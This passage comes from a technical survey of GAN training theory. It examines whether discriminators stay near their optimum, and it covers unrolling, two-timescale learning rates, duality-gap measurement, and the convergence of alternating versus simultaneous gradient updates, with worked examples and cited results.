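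If several generated points share a neighbourhood and their combined probability exceeds that of the real point, one of the rates turns negative and the points move apart. This instability works against mode collapse. But the same formulas can make wrong arrangements stable. Suppose 80% of the data are at A and 20% at B, and the generator has two points with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With $\lambda = \sigma = \mu = 1$, the correct placement is stable. The swapped placement, with 0.8 at B and 0.2 at A, is also stable, with a slowest rate of 0.26 at B and 0.17 at A. Its JSD is 0.19, and training that starts near it stays there, even though the model can represent the data exactly. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (2022), which introduced this model, proves that it has stable bad minima.

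### What local results leave open

A local theorem guarantees that training close to the solution will stay close and improve. It does not specify how close training must be, or explain how a generator that begins with random weights gets there. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge these limits in their own theorem, and add that it does not establish that a suitable equilibrium exists. These limits matter in practice. Huang and colleagues trained networks with an R1 penalty that met the theorem's formal requirement for such a penalty, but training still diverged early on.

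A stronger theory would follow the weights from the start of training. For the Dirac-GAN with an R1 penalty, the shrinking squared distance $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ provides such a theory, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for deep networks in general. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) gives one for a different simplified model. The data consist of noise plus a signal that varies along a few hidden directions in a very high-dimensional space. A linear generator has to learn those directions, against a discriminator that scores a sample by the squared length of its projection onto the discriminator's own directions. As the dimension grows, the random course of training approaches the solution of a fixed set of differential equations, which describes the entire path.

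In this model, the generator learns nothing about a direction whose signal falls below a threshold, and too strong a signal can make the correct solution unstable. The generator also has built-in assumptions about how strongly its samples vary along each direction. If these assumptions are too low, the correct directions can become unstable, and training may settle where the learned directions only partly line up with the real ones. Even with all the strengths right, training can fail if the generator assigns them to the wrong combinations of directions. Bond and Doğan regard these mechanisms as proved for their model and as hypotheses for deeper networks.

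## Whether a few discriminator steps keep it near its optimum

The 2014 convergence argument requires an optimal discriminator in every cycle, but Algorithm 1 trains it for only $k$ gradient steps. Later that year, *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (Goodfellow, 2014) described how this can fail. The generator should lower $C(G)$, the highest value of $V(G, D)$ that any discriminator could reach against it, but in practice it lowers $V(G, D)$ for the current discriminator. Because $V(G, D)$ is only a lower bound on $C(G)$, a generator step can lower $V$ while $C$ stays the same or rises. Training could then oscillate instead of converging.

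Goodfellow thought non-convergence might explain why GANs underfitted, though he had no positive evidence for this. Nobody had shown a GAN memorising a rich training set, which surprised him because backpropagation computes a GAN's gradient without the approximations that hamper other models.

### The two-image game with a frozen discriminator

Goodfellow attributed the risk of non-convergence to the non-convex problem of training weights, and held that alternating updates of $p_g$ itself are guaranteed to converge. That guarantee applies only if the discriminator stays near its optimum as $p_g$ changes. In the earlier example with two images, A and B, the generator starts at $(0.9, 0.1)$, where the optimal discriminator is $(0.357, 0.833)$. Suppose the discriminator stays fixed at those values while the generator takes steps of size 0.1. The slope never changes, so every step moves 0.0675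 of the probability from A to B.

| Generator steps | Probability of A | $V$ against the frozen $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | −1.183 | −1.183 |
| 6 | 0.495 | −1.730 | −1.386 |
| 12 | 0.090 | −2.276 | −1.169 |
| 14 | 0 | −2.398 | −0.955 |

The generator passes the data distribution on its sixth step and keeps going because the discriminator is frozen. From there $V$ keeps falling while $C$ rises. After 12 steps the generator is farther from the data than it was at the start, and by step 14 it produces only B. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

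How many updates the discriminator needs depends on how fast it learns. Near the solution of this game, one discriminator step with a learning rate of 0.1 closes 40% of the gap between $D$ and $D^*$, and five steps close 92%. A few steps are therefore enough here if the generator moves slowly, as the 2014 paper assumed. But this discriminator sets its two values freely and $V$ is concave in them, so gradient ascent has only one maximum to reach. When the discriminator is a neural network, $V$ need not be concave in its weights, so gradient ascent may not reach $D^*$.

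### Two Gaussians and two intervals

*On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2018) studies a GAN simple enough to compare an exactly optimal discriminator with one that takes gradient steps. The data are numbers drawn from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and unknown means. The generator is a mixture of the same form, and its two means are its only weights. The paper uses two Gaussians because with one, the simple dynamics always converge and there is no second mode to lose.

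The loss is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same region. To compute it, the discriminator has to find the region where the true density exceeds the generator's. The difference between two such mixtures changes sign at most three times, so this region has at most two pieces. Li and colleagues could therefore use a discriminator that outputs 1 inside two intervals and 0 elsewhere, with the four endpoints as its parameters, and still have it be exactly optimal for some choice of endpoints.

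Their Theorem 4.1 covers a generator that takes each gradient step against the best pair of intervals. Suppose all true and starting means lie between $-B$ and $B$, the two true means are at least $\delta$ apart, and so are the two starting means. Then for small enough $\delta$, some step size and number of steps bring the generator within $\delta$ of the data in total variation. The number of steps grows steeply with $B$, because a generator that starts far from the data gets gradients of order $e^{-B^2}$.

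The distance is neither convex nor smooth in the means, so standard results on gradient descent don't apply. The proof uses four facts instead.

1. Away from the solution the gradient has a lower bound, unless a generator mean coincides exactly with a true mean. (A tiny amount of random noise in the updates avoids such coincidences.)
2. Over one small step the gradient changes by at most half its length, so the step reliably lowers the distance.
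3. The two generator means never come closer together than $\delta$.
4. They never run off to infinity.

This supports the 2014 argument in parameter space, where it was weakest. But the theorem does not resolve the problem Arjovsky and Bottou raised, because Gaussians overlap everywhere, so even an optimal discriminator gives the generator a usable gradient.

### What happens with gradient steps

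Li and colleagues then replaced the discriminator's best intervals with intervals updated by gradient steps. They set the true means to −0.5 and 0.5 and chose the generator's starting means from a grid between −1 and 1. From each grid point they ran training 120 times with random starting intervals, for 3,000 steps of size 0.3. They counted a run as successful if it finished within 0.1 of the data distribution in total variation.

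Training with the optimal discriminator always succeeded, except when the two generator means started out equal. When the discriminator was updated by gradient steps instead, training from random starts failed more than half the time. Giving the discriminator many more steps than the generator did not fix this.

The threshold of 0.1 is odd. The true means are only one standard deviation apart, so a generator with both means at 0 is already within 0.058 of the data and should count as a success. But Li and colleagues report that every method failed when the means started equal, so they may have applied a stricter criterion than the one they describe. Either way, the failed runs were far from the data.

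Their gradient dynamics are also simultaneous, so the test does not measure the alternating updates of Algorithm 1.

### Discriminator collapse

One cause of the failures appears even when the generator is fixed, so it does not depend on the order of updates. In one example, the true means are −2 and 2 and the generator's are −1 and 2.5. The true density is higher to the left of about −1.5 and between about 0.66 and 2.25. The best discriminator covers those two intervals and gives a difference of 0.24 between the distributions.

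Suppose one interval instead starts at $[-1, 0.2]$, where the generator's density is higher throughout. An interval of any width there lowers the discriminator's score, so gradient ascent moves its endpoints together until it closes. If the other interval settles at $[0.66, 2.25]$, the discriminator measures a difference of only 0.05, about a fifth of the largest it could measure. Every step raised its score, but it is now at a local maximum, and further training will keep it there.

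Li and colleagues call this discriminator collapse. When both networks train, both intervals can eventually close. The discriminator then outputs 0 everywhere, so the generator gets no gradient and stops moving. Since the densities no longer change, the intervals stay closed. Training with the absolute value of the loss succeeded more often but had the same problem.

More discriminator steps don't necessarily give a better discriminator. The theorem needs the global maximum over discriminators, but $k$ gradient steps lead towards a nearby local maximum, however large $k$ is.

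### Unrolling the discriminator

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) proposes a three-part training cycle intended to get closer to the true objective without training the discriminator to completion.

1. Starting from the discriminator's current weights $\psi$, take $K$ trial steps up the gradient of $V$, arriving at $\psi_K$.
2. Update the generator to lower $V(\theta, \psi_K)$, taking into account that $\psi_K$ itself depends on the generator's weights $\theta$.
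3. Discard the trial steps and give the discriminator one ordinary update from $\psi$.

The generator's gradient then has two terms:

$$\frac{dV(\theta, \psi_K)}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial \psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}$$

Algorithm 1 with $k = K$ uses only the first term. The second term measures how the discriminator's response would change if the generator moved. It vanishes at $K = 0$, where there is no response, and as $K$ goes to infinity, because $\psi_K$ reaches a local maximum, where $\partial V/\partial\psi_K$ is zero. It therefore matters only for finite $K > 0$, which covers all practical training.

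In the two-image game, suppose the generator has reached the right answer, $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the discriminator is still at $(0.357, 0.833)$. The ordinary gradient pushes probability from A to B with strength 0.675. One discriminator step of size 0.1 reduces the push to 0.178. If that step is a trial step and the generator's gradient includes the second term, the push is 0.036. The generator then nearly stops at the right answer, even though the discriminator is still far from its optimum.

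Metz and colleagues tested the idea on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster and never spread out, while the version with 10 unrolling steps converged to the data. In a harder test, they combined three handwritten digits into each colour image and counted how many of the 1,000 possible combinations appeared among 25,600 generated images. They used small networks because larger ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling.

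| Unrolling steps | Combinations found, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Combinations found, discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

More unrolling helped overall, but a single unrolling step seemed to hurt with the larger discriminator. A single step also worsened the match to the data in a test on coloured digits, and Metz and colleagues suspect that it introduces oscillation. On CIFAR-10 the samples looked equally good with and without unrolling, but the unrolled generators could reproduce training images more closely, which suggests they dropped less of the data.

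*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* also tested updating the generator against the unrolled discriminator without the second gradient term on the circle of Gaussians, and the full version did better. This comparison is the best evidence that the benefit comes from more than the extra discriminator steps. The computation for each update grows linearly with $K$, the number of unrolled steps.

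Metz and colleagues did not prove that unrolled training converges. In tests by Li and colleagues, unrolling with five steps succeeded more often than plain gradient steps but still often failed. The unrolled steps follow the gradient of the same objective as real discriminator steps, so a discriminator interval that would collapse in training also collapses during unrolling.

### Two learning rates

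The 2014 paper's argument requires the generator to change slowly, and the obvious way to slow it is to give it a smaller learning rate. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved a convergence theorem for this scheme in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Both networks take one minibatch step at a time, each with its own learning rate. The theorem, which comes from Vivek Borkar's earlier work on stochastic approximation, has five assumptions.

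1. The gradients of both losses change at a bounded rate as the weights change. Networks of rectifiers violate this.
2. Both learning rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sums are infinite and fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite. The generator's rate shrinks faster, so that its ratio to the discriminator's rate also tends to zero.
3. Minibatch noise averages to zero and has bounded variance.
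4. For every fixed generator $\theta$, training the discriminator leads to a local attractor $\lambda(\theta)$, a point that draws in all nearby starts, and $\lambda(\theta)$ moves at a bounded rate as $\theta$ changes. Training the generator against $\lambda(\theta)$ leads in turn to a local attractor $\theta^*$.
5. The weights stay bounded.

Training then converges with probability 1 to the pair $(\theta^*, \lambda(\theta^*))$, which is a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change to its own weights. If both learning rates shrink at the same speed, the known results guarantee only that training keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, and that neighbourhood may be very large.

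The theorem relies most on its fourth assumption, that the discriminator would settle if the generator stood still, and that the generator would settle if the discriminator always kept up. The Dirac-GAN violates the first half, because its discriminator gets steeper without limit when the generator is held anywhere off the data. Heusel and colleagues suggest adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to make the assumption hold. Even then, the theorem shows only that a slow generator keeps the discriminator near $\lambda(\theta)$, which need only be a local attractor. It can therefore be a poor discriminator and may not be the optimum $D^*$.

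Their experiments do not follow the theorem closely. They used fixed learning rates chosen for each dataset, and for DCGAN the *generator's* rate was 50 times the discriminator's on a set of celebrity faces and 5 times on CIFAR-10. Heusel and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theory, because the size of a weight update does not determine how much it disturbs the other network. That is reasonable for networks in general, but it means we can't use the learning rates to check whether a given run meets the second assumption.

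Separate rates improved the results. The best FID fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on the faces, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10. In the tests with penalised Wasserstein GANs, the critic's rate was three times the generator's, and the critic took one step per generator step instead of five. The best FID in these tests fell from 29.3 to 24.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 20.5 to 9.5 on photographs of bedrooms. Some of the gain may come from tuning two rates instead of one.

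### How slow is slow enough

The theorem of Heusel and colleagues has no explicit rates. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2025) provides explicit rates for a general problem, $\min_x \max_y f(x, y)$, where $x$ corresponds to the generator's weights and $y$ to the discriminator's. The function $f$ may be non-convex in $x$ but must be concave in $y$, and $y$ must stay in a bounded convex set. The function $\Phi(x) = \max_y f(x, y)$ corresponds to $C(G)$.

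Their strongest result assumes that $f$ is smooth and strongly concave in $y$, meaning that its downward curvature never falls below some positive number. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest curvature to this lower bound. The best response $y^*(x)$ then moves at most $\kappa$ times as far as $x$ does, so it moves slowly when $x$ does. A single ascent step per cycle closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to $y^*(x)$, and if the learning rate for $x$ is small enough, this exceeds the distance $y^*(x)$ moves away. Under these assumptions, it is a theorem that the discriminator stays near its optimum, which the 2014 paper asserted without proof.

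However, the result of Lin and colleagues requires a very small learning rate for $x$. The rate for $y$ is $16(\kappa + 1)^2$ times as large, which is about 163,000 times when $\kappa = 100$. Heusel and colleagues used a ratio of 3 for their Wasserstein GANs. Lin and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they cite a local analysis in which a ratio proportional to $\kappa$ is enough.

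If $f$ is concave but not strongly concave in $y$, the best response can jump when $x$ changes slightly, and the iterate $y$ may remain far from it. The proof then tracks the shortfall in score, $\Phi(x) - f(x, y)$, instead of the distance between $y$ and the best response. The proof still works, but its bound on the number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

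Both results guarantee only that $\Phi$ is nearly flat at some iterate, not necessarily the last one.

With the standard GAN loss, concavity holds if the logit is linear in the discriminator's weights, as in the Dirac-GAN, but not for a deep discriminator. Lin and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a proof that without it, even deciding whether an approximate solution exists is NP-hard, so in the worst case no efficient method is likely to exist. That is a mathematical reason to assume concavity, but the theorem still does not cover ordinary GANs. It also does not cover the two-interval discriminator of Li and colleagues, which can get stuck at a local maximum however slowly the generator moves.

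### A penalty on the generator

Every remedy so far concerns how well the discriminator follows the generator. Munk, Harvey and Wood (2020), in *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training*, instead steer the generator towards points where the discriminator is already optimal. They prove for a broad class of GANs that if the discriminator is optimal and the relevant derivatives exist, the generator's ordinary gradient equals the gradient of the true objective. They add that the assumption of an optimal discriminator is "essentially never true in practice", and that nobody can calculate the size of the resulting error.

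Their method adds a term to the generator's loss, $\lambda\,\|\nabla_\psi V\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient that trains the discriminator. This gradient is normally zero when the discriminator is optimal, so the term is large when the discriminator is far from optimal. Mescheder and colleagues, and Nagarajan and Kolter, had used the same quantity to damp circling. The new penalty doesn't change the discriminator's updates and has no effect when the discriminator is optimal, so the 2014 argument still applies.

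In the two-image game with $D$ at $(0.357, 0.833)$, the penalty is zero at $(0.9, 0.1)$, the generator for which this discriminator is optimal. If the generator has since moved to the data distribution, the penalty pulls it back towards $(0.9, 0.1)$. The penalty holds the generator near its old position until the discriminator catches up, but contains no information of its own about where the data lie. The discriminator's gradient is also zero at a poor local maximum, so a zero gradient does not show that the discriminator is optimal.

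The results are good but uneven. On handwritten digits, a penalised Wasserstein GAN with this term and one critic step reached a best FID 28% lower than the same network with five critic steps and without the term. On CIFAR-10, two discriminator steps with the term gave an FID of 14.5 and five steps without it gave 15.0, a difference within the noise. On small face images, the term lowered the final FID of StyleGAN2, a strong image generator, by 7.5%. The term made no clear difference with two other GAN losses. Munk and colleagues conclude that the term narrows the gap between theory and practice, but FID evaluates the generated images, and they did not measure how close the discriminator came to its optimum.

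### Measuring the distance from the optimum

The quantity that would settle the matter is the shortfall $\max_{D'} V(G, D') - V(G, D)$ at ordinary moments of training. The closest thing to a direct measurement is the duality gap, which Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed as a way to follow training. With $M = V/2$, it is

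$$\max_{D'} M(G, D') - \min_{G'} M(G', D).$$

To estimate the first term, they freeze the generator, copy the discriminator and train the copy for a fixed number of extra steps. For the second term, they freeze the discriminator and train a copy of the generator in the same way. They use separate parts of the data to train the GAN, train the copies and compute the scores, so that memorised examples do not inflate the result.

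The gap is zero at an equilibrium, and with networks of unlimited capacity it is at least as large as the JSD. On toy mixtures of Gaussians, it fell to zero in runs that converged, and it was large and oscillated in runs that jumped between clusters. On handwritten digits, it stayed flat and well above zero when the generator had settled on a single class of digit, so training had stabilized without reaching the data distribution.

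The duality gap is the sum of the discriminator's shortfall and the generator's, so it doesn't show how large either one is. In the two-image game, the gap is 0.61 when the generator is at $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the discriminator is exactly optimal, and all of it is the generator's shortfall. If the discriminator stays the same and the generator matches the data distribution, the gap is 0.51, of which 0.17 is the discriminator's shortfall. Grnarova and colleagues report the gap and its first term, but not the discriminator's shortfall, which is the first term minus the current score.

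Even that number would be an estimate, since computing the exact gap is NP-hard, according to *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020). A copy of the discriminator that starts at its current weights may also stop at a local maximum. For the two-interval discriminator that registers 0.05, this method would show a shortfall of zero, when the real shortfall is 0.19. Retraining from scratch avoids starting at that maximum. Arjovsky and Bottou obtained near-perfect discriminators this way, which suggests that the discriminators used to train their DCGAN generators were far from optimal.

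A simpler measure compares the discriminator's loss, $-V$, with $\log 4$, its value at the ideal solution. In *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023) trained GANs with 100 random settings on handwritten digits. For each of three GAN losses, they found a moderate to strong rank correlation between a discriminator loss closer to its ideal value and better FID. But this gap measures distance from the final equilibrium, and a discriminator can be far from that equilibrium even when it is optimal for the current generator. At $(0.9, 0.1)$ in the two-image game, the optimal discriminator's loss is 1.18, while $\log 4$ is 1.39. Hazimeh and Ponomareva also point out that a network whose weights are all zero matches the ideal value without any training.

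They then adjusted the discriminator's learning rate during training to keep its loss near $\log 4$. An optimal discriminator has a loss below $\log 4$ whenever the generator is wrong, so this rule slows the discriminator's learning just when it gets close to $D^*$. The rule improved FID by up to 27% and cut the tuning needed by about a factor of ten in many cases. These results, and the worse fit that Fedus and colleagues found at 100 discriminator updates, are hard to reconcile with the view that a discriminator closer to $D^*$ always gives a better generator.

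### Whether a stationary limit matches the data

Even when the discriminator stays near its optimum, the theorems on separate learning rates show only that training reaches a local Nash equilibrium or a point where $\Phi$ is nearly flat. Neither kind of point is defined in terms of $p_{\text{data}}$.

The two-interval GAN has local Nash equilibria with the wrong distribution. One occurs when the generator again has means −1 and 2.5 and both of the discriminator's intervals are closed at a point where the generator's density is higher than the data's. Opening an interval slightly would lower the discriminator's score, and moving the generator's means would change nothing because the discriminator outputs 0 everywhere. Neither network can gain by a small change, yet the generator is 0.24 away from the data in total variation. The theorem of Heusel and colleagues excludes this equilibrium because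 the generator stays there without being attracted to it, but that exclusion comes from the theorem's fourth assumption, not from any property of the data.

A flat $\Phi$ also doesn't guarantee that the generator matches the data distribution. In the earlier Wasserstein example with two parallel lines, every wrong generator position is a stationary point of the JSD. Lin, Jin and Jordan aim for stationary points because, in general, no algorithm can find even a reasonable approximation of the global minimum of $\Phi$.

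To get from a stationary point to $p_{\text{data}}$, a proof must also show that the objective has no bad stationary points. Li and colleagues do this for their mixtures with the lower bound on the gradient, so they can prove convergence to the data distribution. They derive the bound from the densities of two pairs of Gaussians, and it does not carry over to a generator network.

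## Whether taking turns works better than updating both networks at once

The order of the updates matters only because the steps have finite size. The continuous-time calculation in which the Dirac-GAN circles assumes infinitely small steps, so it applies to both alternating and simultaneous updates.

### Both orders on a game with two weights

In a game with value $\theta\psi$, the generator lowers the value by changing $\theta$ and the discriminator raises it by changing $\psi$, so the solution is $(\theta, \psi) = (0, 0)$. Near its own solution, the Dirac-GAN is this game with the sign of $\psi$ flipped and the learning rate halved.

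With learning rate $h$, a simultaneous step is

$$\theta' = \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi' = \psi + h\theta.$$

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms and gives $\theta'^2 + \psi'^2 = (1 + h^2)(\theta^2 + \psi^2)$. For $h = 0.1$, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so a run that starts at distance 1 is at 1.64 after 100 steps and at 145 after 1,000. The distance grows because each step moves along the tangent to a circle centered on the solution and ends outside that circle. This happens for any positive $h$, though the divergence is slower when $h$ is smaller.

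An alternating cycle, with the discriminator first, is

$$\psi' = \psi + h\theta, \qquad \theta' = \theta - h\psi'.$$

This cycle leaves the quantity $Q = \theta^2 + \psi^2 + h\theta\psi$ unchanged. Because $\psi + h\theta = \psi'$, we can write $Q = \theta^2 + \psi\psi'$. After the cycle, $\theta' + h\psi' = \theta$, so the new value is $Q' = \psi'^2 + \theta\theta'$. The difference is

$$Q' - Q = \psi'(\psi' - \psi) - \theta(\theta - \theta') = \psi' h\theta - \theta h\psi' = 0.$$

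Starting from $\theta = 1$, $\psi = 0$ with $h = 0.1$, the weights therefore stay on the ellipse $\theta^2 + \psi^2 + 0.1\,\theta\psi = 1$. Their distance from the solution always stays between 0.976 and 1.026, so alternating updates neither diverge nor converge here. The curve is an ellipse for any $h$ below 2. At $h = 2$, $Q$ becomes $(\theta + \psi)^2$, and keeping it constant no longer keeps the weights bounded.

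Comparing areas gives the same result. A discriminator step shifts $\psi$ by an amount that depends only on $\theta$, so it shears a patch of starting points without changing its area. A generator step likewise shifts $\theta$ by an amount that depends only on $\psi$. An alternating cycle therefore preserves area, while a simultaneous step multiplies it by $1 + h^2$. While the weights rotate around the solution, each cycle or simultaneous step multiplies their distance from it, on average, by the square root of the area factor.

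Extra discriminator steps do not help, because each one is another shear and preserves area. With $k$ discriminator steps per cycle, $\psi' = \psi + kh\theta$. For $k = 5$ and the same start, the generator still swings between about $-1$ and 1, while $\psi$ reaches 2.25 instead of 1, and a lap takes 28 cycles instead of 63. In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin proved the corresponding result for the Dirac-GAN with any numbers of discriminator and generator steps. At the solution, both eigenvalues of the alternating cycle have absolute value exactly 1, unless the steps are so large that one exceeds 1. This result rules out fast convergence but not very slow convergence. In their simulations, the weights moved in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging.

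### Averages that converge

Although the weights circle, their average tends to the solution. Each discriminator step adds $h\theta$ to $\psi$, so after $T$ cycles the average of the generator's weights is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\theta_t = \frac{\psi_T - \psi_0}{hT}.$$

With alternating updates, $\psi_T$ stays bounded, so for $h = 0.1$ the average is at most about $10/T$. The identity also holds for simultaneous updates, but there $\psi_T$ grows exponentially. To keep it bounded over $T$ steps, $h$ must shrink to about $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the bound on the average then falls only as about $1.65/\sqrt{T}$.

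Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, proved the general version for bilinear games, whose value is $x_1^\top A x_2$ for unrestricted vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a matrix $A$. A quantity like $Q$ stays constant, and if the geometric mean of the two learning rates is below $2/\|A\|$, where $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector, the strategies keep returning close to earlier positions. They note that alternating updates coincide with leapfrog integration, which physicists use to simulate orbits because it roughly preserves energy, while simultaneous updates coincide with Euler's method, which does not preserve it.

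They also bounded each player's regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by using one fixed strategy throughout. A player who starts at $x^0$ and uses learning rate $\eta$ has regret at most $\|x - x^0\|^2/\eta$ against any fixed strategy $x$, however long the game lasts and however the opponent plays. The proof shows that each update changes the squared length of the player's strategy vector by exactly $\eta$ times the payoff since the previous update, so the total payoff depends only on the first and last strategies.

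Most games that people want to solve restrict the strategies. In a matrix game such as rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses probabilities, which cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Nan, Das Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent–Ascent in Bilinear Games*, studied updates that move any strategy leaving this set back to the nearest point in it. They assumed an interior equilibrium, in which both players use every action with positive probability. If $\eta$ is at most the smallest of those probabilities divided by $\|A\|$, then

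$$\text{duality gap of the average strategies} \le \frac{9 + 4\eta\|A\|}{\eta T}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss, the smallest probability is 1/3 and $\|A\| = \sqrt{3}$, so $\eta$ can be 0.19 and the bound is about $54/T$.

The proof uses an energy much like $Q$, measured from the equilibrium. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the strategies first hit the boundary of the allowed set repeatedly, losing energy each time. They then settled into a cycle in the interior, where the energy was constant and the gap fell as $1/T$. The proof uses the energy lost at the boundary to bound the error the boundary causes. Without an interior equilibrium the energy can rise again, and Nan and colleagues proved the $1/T$ rate only for starting points close to an equilibrium.

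For more general bilinear games on bounded convex sets, they numerically computed the worst-case gap for each $T$ from 5 to 50, using the best fixed learning rate for each $T$. It approached a $1/T$ decline with alternating updates but appeared limited to $1/\sqrt{T}$ with simultaneous updates. This is strong evidence for short runs, but it does not prove either rate for long ones. On random matrix games with a fixed learning rate and a million iterations, alternating updates again converged at a $1/T$ rate, while simultaneous updates failed to converge.

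Averaging works in a matrix game because the average of two lists of probabilities is another valid mixture. The GAN equivalent would be to keep every generator from the run and pick one at random for each sample, which is different from averaging the network's weights. Suppose a generator with weights $a$ and $b$ outputs $abz$, where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the data follow the same distribution. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both reproduce the data distribution exactly, but their average, $(0, 0)$, outputs 0 for every $z$. Theorems about averages in bilinear games therefore don't imply that averaging a generator's weights over training gives a good generator.

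### Games with damping

Taking turns can make the last iterate converge if the game already has some damping. An R1 penalty on the discriminator changes the value to $\theta\psi - \gamma\psi^2/2$. The discriminator's step then also shrinks $\psi$ by a factor of $1 - h\gamma$, and the two orders multiply areas by

$$\text{simultaneous: } 1 - h\gamma + h^2, \qquad \text{alternating: } 1 - h\gamma.$$

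With step size $h = 0.1$ and a weak penalty, $\gamma = 0.05$, 100 simultaneous steps multiply the distance by about 1.28, while 100 alternating cycles multiply it by about 0.78. Simultaneous updates converge only if $h$ is below $\gamma$, here 0.05, while alternating updates converge for any $h$ up to about 1.95.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, proved similar results for larger games. Their main theorem covers strongly convex–strongly concave games, in which the value curves upwards in one player's weights and downwards in the other's, with curvature of at least some $\mu > 0$ everywhere. Let $L$ be an upper limit on all curvatures, including the coupling between the players, and let $\kappa = L/\mu$. Near the solution, each simultaneous step multiplies the error by at most $1 - 1/(4\kappa^2)$,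 and each alternating cycle by at most $1 - 1/(2\kappa)$. For $\kappa = 100$, these bounds guarantee that the error shrinks tenfold within about 92,000 simultaneous steps or 460 alternating cycles. The bounds differ because rotation forces simultaneous updates to use a very small learning rate, while alternating updates can use $1/(2L)$.

These results are local. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, proved convergence from any start, with a separate condition number for each source of difficulty. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the smallest curvatures in the two players' weights. The numbers $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ are each player's own ratio of largest to smallest curvature, and $\kappa_{xy}$ is the strength of the coupling divided by $\sqrt{\mu_x\mu_y}$. The number of steps grows as

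- $\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}^2$ for simultaneous updates, which no choice of fixed learning rates can improve in the worst case;
- at most $\kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}(\sqrt{\kappa_x} + \sqrt{\kappa_y})$ for alternating updates.

With $\kappa_x = \kappa_y = 100$, the formulas give the following values, which leave out constant factors.

| Coupling $\kappa_{xy}$ | Simultaneous | Alternating |
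|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 400 |
| 100 | 10,200 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,200 | 20,200 |

The update order therefore matters a great deal when the coupling between the players dominates, but little when they barely affect each other. If all the condition numbers equal $\kappa$, the alternating bound grows as $\kappa^{1.5}$, which is worse than the local rate of $\kappa$. Lee and colleagues suspect that some of this gap is real, although a numerical search suggested that the exponent is at most about 1.4.

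Lee and colleagues also proposed Alex-GDA, in which a player computes its gradient at a point beyond the one its opponent has just reached. In the game $\theta\psi$, suppose the generator computes its gradient at a point $c$ times as far along the discriminator's latest step. Each cycle then multiplies area by $1 + (1 - c)h^2$. Setting $c = 0$ gives simultaneous updates, $c = 1$ gives alternating updates, and any larger $c$ gives convergence if $h$ is small enough. With $c = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, the distance to the equilibrium falls to about 0.61 of its initial value in 100 cycles. They proved that Alex-GDA converges on every bilinear game, and it needs no extra gradient computations.

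A GAN does not meet the conditions of the strongly convex–strongly concave theorems, because at the solution its value has no curvature in the generator's weights. A second local theorem by Zhang and colleagues fits better. It requires curvature only in the discriminator's weights, as long as every change in the generator's weights affects the discriminator's gradient. The penalised game above meets these conditions, and the theorem's bound for alternating updates, $\sqrt{1 - h\gamma}$ per cycle, matches the area calculation exactly. Far from the solution, a GAN's value is not convex–concave in the weights, so these theorems do not apply.

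Momentum can cancel the advantage of alternating. Optimisers such as Adam use momentum, which adds a multiple $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one. In *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025) derived differential equations for both update orders with momentum. In bilinear games, simultaneous updates diverge for every $\beta$, while alternating updates converge if $\beta$ is negative and the learning rate is small. In the game $\theta\psi$ with $h = 0.1$, alternating updates with $\beta = 0.5$ increase the distance from the equilibrium by about 3% per cycle, compared with 0.5% for simultaneous updates without momentum. Adam also rescales each weight's step, so this calculation does not describe it exactly.

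### Differential equations for each order

The plain update field is the same for both orders. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, added the first correction for finite steps. They found that training with finite steps closely follows continuous training on slightly different losses. With equal learning rates and one step each, the generator in effect minimises

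$$V \mp \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla_\psi V\|^2 + \frac{h}{4}\,\|\nabla_\theta V\|^2,$$

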